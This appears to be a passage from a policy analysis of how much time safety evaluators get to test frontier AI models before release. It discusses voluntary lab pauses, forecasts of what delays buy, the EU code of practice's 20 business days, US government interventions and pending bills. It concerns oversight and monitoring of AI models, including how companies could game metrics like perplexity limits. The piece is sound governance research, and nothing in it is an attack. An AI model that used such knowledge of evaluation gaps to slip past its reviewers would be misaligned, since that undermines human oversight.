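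An expiry date could give a periodic report similar force. If a report was more than six months old, or the company hadn't answered a serious objection from an outside reviewer, new models couldn't rely on it, and each would need its own full assessment until the company had dealt with the problem. The extra assessments would burden product teams, giving them a reason to want the report finished.

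Behavioural tests of the final version should stay tied to the release. If a lab moves the weapons trials, the security analysis and the company-wide questions out of the last weeks before launch, its reviewers can spend those weeks on the behavioural tests and on deciding whether to release. The lab would have to keep those weeks in the schedule, though, because a product team that sees fewer tests before launch will be tempted to launch earlier.

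## Who can make sure that reviewers get enough time?

A lab can promise its reviewers a fixed number of weeks and then break the promise when a rival launches a better model. Other companies, standards bodies and governments could make that promise harder to break. So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how long to wait before a release.

### What Anthropic decided on its own

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several voluntary delays on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to improve the model's alignment first, along with the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)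 quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress by January.

The pause in general releases of new frontier models has no fixed length and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse filters. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

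Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable successors.

The training delay and the release pause affect reviewers differently, though some news reports conflated them. The release pause removes the launch date for models that already exist, so reviewers can keep testing them. The training delay postpones a model that nobody can test yet, but it can still help a team with a backlog. The hypothetical team from the queueing calculations could finish one and a half overdue reviews in 42 days if no new model arrived.

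Staff transfers may do more for review capacity than either delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others. Most came from teams that build and run the models, so they will need time to learn the work, but they will still be there after the six weeks end.

### How much time do these delays buy?

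The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the estimate assumes Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, which presumably recovers most of the lost progress. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

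This estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't measure the benefit of having better security when training starts, which was Anthropic's main reason for waiting.

The group expects more from waiting periods before a new model may be used for AI research. The table combines the group's estimates with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same forecasting model to study superintelligence.

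| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to each new model. The total stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. These figures are very uncertain. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

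A fourteen-day wait includes ten working days, as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1. It helps reviewers only if they can use the model during that time and can extend the wait when they find a problem.

Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a company gives up by delaying voluntarily. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another pointed out that moving researchers to safety work is also expensive, which makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely. Anthropic has accepted long delays before. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says the company held Mythos back for four months.

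OpenAI has promised less. A spokesperson said the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). That statement doesn't guarantee reviewers any particular number of days. Employees at both companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and a voluntary delay depends on those executives.

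### Could companies agree on a minimum?

If every company must give reviewers a minimum amount of time, none can get ahead by cutting reviews below it. Suppose two rivals each give evaluators 20 working days. If one cuts this to 10, it can launch two weeks sooner, and the other will be tempted to follow. If it does, both launch two weeks sooner with half the testing time, and neither has gained on the other.

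Amodei hopes that good practices will spread without a formal agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says this almost always makes those companies more interested in adopting them. A guaranteed review window could spread this way too. But Amodei accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade, because rivals copy the speed as well as the safety practices, and Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

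OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more formal arrangement, in which developers would agree on common limits and not cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other methods, partly because companies could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its abilities. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

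A minimum review window is easier to check. An evaluator knows when it got access and when the model came out, so it can report a violation without seeing any trade secrets. However, a company could provide the full window and still let the evaluator learn very little, for example by allowing it only a few requests.

The industry already has a body that could write such a rule. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of frontier AI companies, has published its members' practices for third-party assessments, but it recommends these assessments only "where appropriate". Some lab employees went further in an open letter, discussed in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and called for the ability to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI responded that the world may need to slow development "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to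 prepare now, because they won't have time once the need is urgent.

An agreement between competitors to delay their products could also break competition law, so even a voluntary agreement may need a government's approval.

### Twenty business days in Europe

The European Union's code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) released in July, has the clearest published number for how much time reviewers should get. Companies that sign the code agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. The code states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons.

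The code gives 20 days as an example of adequate time, although Charnock and colleagues at one point call it a requirement. A company could defend a shorter period if the method was simple and the evaluators had used it before. The 20 days also include designing the tests, which can start before anyone has access to the model, so the code doesn't clearly guarantee evaluators 20 days of access.

The commitment applies to both internal and external teams. Under it, evaluators should get enough time, and also enough staff, engineering support and computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them. That would help with the request caps that testers complain about.

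The code lets a company skip external testing if its model is as safe as a reference model, or if it searched early for qualified testers and couldn't find any. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A company that can't find testers has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This exception could become important if every company followed the code. At their recent pace, Anthropic releases a flagship model about every 38 days and OpenAI about every 35. An evaluator that spent 28 calendar days on each model, one at a time, would need 154% of the time available. It would have to turn down at least a third of the models, and the companies might then release those models without outside testing.

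The code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding and requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The 20 days therefore work as a benchmark, and a company that gave evaluators only three days would have to justify the shorter time.

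AEF-1 is a 2025 standard for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets minimum operating conditions, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. Companies and evaluators can write a standard like this into their contracts, although it isn't law. That would save negotiating time, and a small evaluator could cite the standard when a company offers less.

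### When the model changes during the review

Charnock and colleagues point out that the longer the review window, the more a model may change before its release. Suppose evaluators have 20 working days and receive a new version after 15 of them. If the deadline stays the same, they have only five days with the version people will use. If the 20 days start again, the review takes 35 days, which would discourage the developer from fixing the model during the review.

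A minimum testing time for the final version would avoid both problems. Evaluators could get 20 days in total, including at least ten with the release candidate. In the example, the company would have to add five days. Evaluators could still use early snapshots to build their tests and look for obvious dangers, then repeat the most important tests on the final version.

The minimum could also depend on how much is new. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from basic access for minor updates to full access to a model's internals for major advances. A rule could set a minimum number of days for each level, so that a small update wouldn't take up a month of an evaluator's time.

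### How the US government delayed two releases

In June 2026, a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the European figure, but "up to" makes that a maximum, so government testers could get less time. The order also ruled out a licensing requirement.

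The US government has restricted model releases without a formal licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that these decisions amount to licensing in practice.

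These cases show that a government, unlike a standards body, can make companies wait. But Anthropic's models were already in use when the government acted, so its order came too late to secure a full review beforehand. Companies also can't plan around rules they don't know, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Researchers can use review times to tell whether the FDA's reviewers are overloaded, but nobody outside the government can do the same for its AI testers unless their review times are published.

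### What Congress is considering

Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
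| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Under the MONITOR Act, an unfinished review would delay a model's release, as an unfinished FDA review delays a drug's. A regulator that can only block a model is closer to a patent examiner, who must grant a patent unless there are grounds to reject it.

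Amodei also wants a federal law. Lifland quotes proposals for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for company risk assessments whenever a new frontier model enters training or internal use. The government could block training or internal use, following a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying itself.

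Legislation takes time, though. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and Anthropic would release about 14 flagship models in that time at its recent pace.

### Would government testers have enough capacity?

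A legal right to 30 days of review does little if the government has too few reviewers. Together, the seven companies in Segreto's count released a flagship model about every eight days in early 2026. If they all gave the government 30 days with each model, it would have almost four reviews open on average, by Little's law. This is an upper estimate, because two of the companies are Chinese and might not take part. But the government would also need spare capacity, because releases tend to cluster, and enough specialists in biology and hacking for several reviews at once.

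How much a government review delays a release also depends on when it starts. If the company needs 28 days and the government needs 30, the two reviews take 58 days one after the other, but only 30 if they run at the same time. The government can do its review alongside the company's if it has access to the model before release. However, a regulator that has to approve the model also needs to read the company's final report, which isn't finished until the company's review ends. The two reviews could therefore mostly overlap, with perhaps a week at the end for the regulator to question the company's conclusions.

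When both reviews run at the same time, the company's staff have to support the government's testers during their own busiest weeks, and both teams may be testing a model that is still changing. Even so, government testers are worth this trouble in at least one area, because they can use secret information about weapons, and companies can't get that information.

### The case for guaranteed time

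The best argument for a minimum review time is that patent examiners searched less and approved more when they had less time. A lab's reviewers could be under the same pressure, and a guaranteed minimum would protect them without anyone having to prove that a particular review was too short.

A fixed number of days also avoids arguments over whether safeguards are good enough, which reviewers may be unable to settle. Checking whether evaluators had 20 days only requires looking at the dates. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers rules that block training or deployment until safeguards improve, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. But under those rules, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks contested judgements of this kind are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, though he would still rather leave them to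 the government than to the companies.

Evaluators could also hire people and prepare harder tests in advance if they knew they would get a month with every major model.

### The case against it

A longer review delays any good the model would do, but it doesn't make releases less frequent if every review takes the same time and evaluators have enough capacity. If every evaluation took four weeks instead of two, each model would arrive two weeks later, and the gaps between models would stay the same. If evaluators don't have enough capacity, a queue forms and the delays grow.

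Competition is a more serious objection. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company with a three-month lead adds two weeks to its reviews and its rivals don't, it gives up about a sixth of that lead. It loses those two weeks only once, because its researchers can keep working on the next model during the review. Making researchers wait to use a model in their work sets the company back more, because the effects build up with each generation, as the forecasts for superintelligence show.

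An American law would deal with rivalry between American companies but not rivalry with China. Amodei thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. A month of testing would use up only part of a lead measured in months, so a 20-day review window has little bearing on their disagreement and is easier to defend.

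A longer wait before release can also prolong the risks of internal use and theft. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A minimum window before public release should therefore come with limits on internal use during that window.

Finally, an evaluator may not be able to use the whole window. It might get 20 days of access but spend 12 of them finishing work on another company's model. Those 12 days would delay the release without improving the review. The rule would work better if the window started only once the evaluators had working access, an adequate request limit and staff free to begin. A company that couldn't find a free evaluator would have to book one earlier next time, as it already does with computing power for training.
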